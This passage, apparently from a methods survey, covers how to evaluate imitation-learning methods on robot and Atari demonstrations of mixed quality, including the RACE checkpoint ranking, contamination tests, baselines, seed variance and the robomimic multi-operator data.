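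*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks saved versions of a robot policy without running them. It compares the policy's actions with those in successful recordings and ignores differences no larger than the usual variation between recordings in similar situations. It scores each step from 0 to 1, multiplies that score by the scores of all earlier steps, and averages the products. Early errors lower the average more because they make the rest of the recording less relevant. In a ten-step recording that is otherwise perfect, a score of 0.2 on the first step gives an average of 0.2, while the same score on the last step gives 0.92.

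On eight simulated tasks, the average rank correlation with success was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for the ordinary validation loss and −0.22 for the squared error in actions. However, RACE requires recordings known to be successful, which is an external quality label. It also worked better with settings tuned for each task (0.80) than with shared ones (0.69), so anyone using RACE to choose settings must also choose settings for RACE itself.

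Another approach is to tune on a task with a known reward and reuse the settings elsewhere. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) comes close to this. It chose two loss weights from results on one version of the Hopper task and kept them for all the others. This is fair for the other tasks, but the Hopper result benefits from the tuning.

### A test procedure

A sensible first test uses clean data, because a method that looks for bad demonstrations may damage good ones. Beliaev and Pedarsani ran this test, and IRLEED and its baseline scored about the same. Without it, a researcher could easily miss the exaggerated gaps caused by using one α per action.

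The next step is to raise the contamination rate above one half, using more than one kind of noise. The table shows why by extending the example to a very large group of people who make ten choices each, with a true gap of 3. It compares a method that treats everyone as reliable with one that models each person as either careful or random and selects the most probable explanation.

| Unreliable people | Random: trust everyone | Random: estimate reliability | Always B: trust everyone | Always B: estimate reliability |
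|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.1 | minus infinity |
| 70% | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.9 | minus infinity |

The method looks perfect at every rate of random noise, which is the kind it assumes. When the noise comes from people who always choose B, the method is perfect up to a rate of about 42% and then gives the wrong answer with certainty, while the noise-unaware method fails gradually. A test at 10% or 30% would not reveal this.

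The noise-unaware baseline should get the same number of tuning attempts as the proposed method. A useful second baseline is a simple filter that fits the reward once, drops the least probable tenth of the trajectories and refits. In the example with ten people, this filter already gives a gap of 3.1, so any improvement from a more elaborate method should be measured against it.

An upper reference comes from training the noise-unaware method on the reliable data alone. One can then ask how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

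(robust method − baseline) / (upper reference − baseline)

For the ten people, the baseline is 1.8 and the upper reference is 3.07. EM with one α per person closes essentially all of that gap, while EM with one α per choice reaches 2.2 and closes about 30% of it.

Training on each source separately also shows whether the suspect data did any harm. Beliaev and Pedarsani did this for their Atari tests. The table gives the scores from training on the program's games alone and after adding the human games.

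| Game | IQ, program only | IQ, both | IRLEED, program only | IRLEED, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 754 | 755 | 768 | 910 |
| Qbert | 8,092 | 8,182 | 8,049 | 9,336 |

The human games hardly affected IQ, so IRLEED had no damage to prevent. IRLEED did better because it learned something from those games that IQ did not.

Each test needs several random seeds, which should vary the contaminated demonstrations as well as the training run. The Atari tests used five seeds, and Beliaev and Pedarsani give a spread of 61 points for IRLEED and 54 for IQ on Space Invaders. If these are standard deviations, the 155-point difference between the methods is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. More seeds can't replace more tasks, however. In the *RACE* experiments, the validation loss had an average correlation of 0.52 with success over 80 training runs, but the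 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.93 after allowing for differences between the eight tasks.

Finally, evaluators should inspect the demonstrations that the method down-weighted, since these may include rare but correct behaviour, such as a shortcut that few drivers know. One test is to add a small group of skilled demonstrators who take an unusual route and measure how much weight they keep. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Kim, Nah and Lee disturbed a robot policy in two ways that changed its average action error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while larger ones only at critical moments, such as aligning a lid with a box, lowered it by 40 points.

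### Data with known differences in skill

Artificial noise usually resembles the noise that some method assumes, so demonstrations recorded by people of different skill levels make a better final test. Mandlekar and colleagues released a widely used collection, robomimic, in 2021. Its multi-operator data come from six people, two at each of three levels of proficiency, who each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Beliaev and colleagues used these data for the nut-and-rod test of ILEED.

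For a fair test, researchers should remove the proficiency levels and shuffle the recordings, since their order can reveal who made them. A method that estimates one β_i per person may keep the operator numbers. The researchers fix every setting and the stopping time before they look at the levels, which they use only for scoring.

Six operators provide limited evidence about detection. A random ranking would put the two least skilled operators last one time in 15, and all three skill levels in the right order one time in 90. Scoring the 300 recordings separately looks more precise, but they come from the same six people, whose personal habits could explain the result. Each recording is also labelled by its operator's skill rather than its own quality, so a method that correctly flags a skilled operator's clumsy attempt as unreliable is marked wrong.

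Most papers on the methods in earlier sections used their own mixtures of good and bad demonstrations, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. *DataMIL* (2025), from research on selecting training data for robots, provides a recent comparison on shared data. It estimates how much each sample helps a policy on a target task, then trains on the top 10%. In four simulated manipulation tasks, the available data included expert and suboptimal demonstrations from many tasks. Policies trained on the selected samples did substantially better than those trained on all the data or only the target examples. Selecting samples by a substitute measure, which doesn't require running the policies, was only slightly worse than selecting them by the policies' actual success.

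This result supports selecting data, but it is weaker evidence that unreliable demonstrations can be detected without labels. *DataMIL* relies on examples of the target task to determine which data helps. The full data set also contained demonstrations of other tasks, so part of the gain may come from leaving out skilled but irrelevant behaviour.
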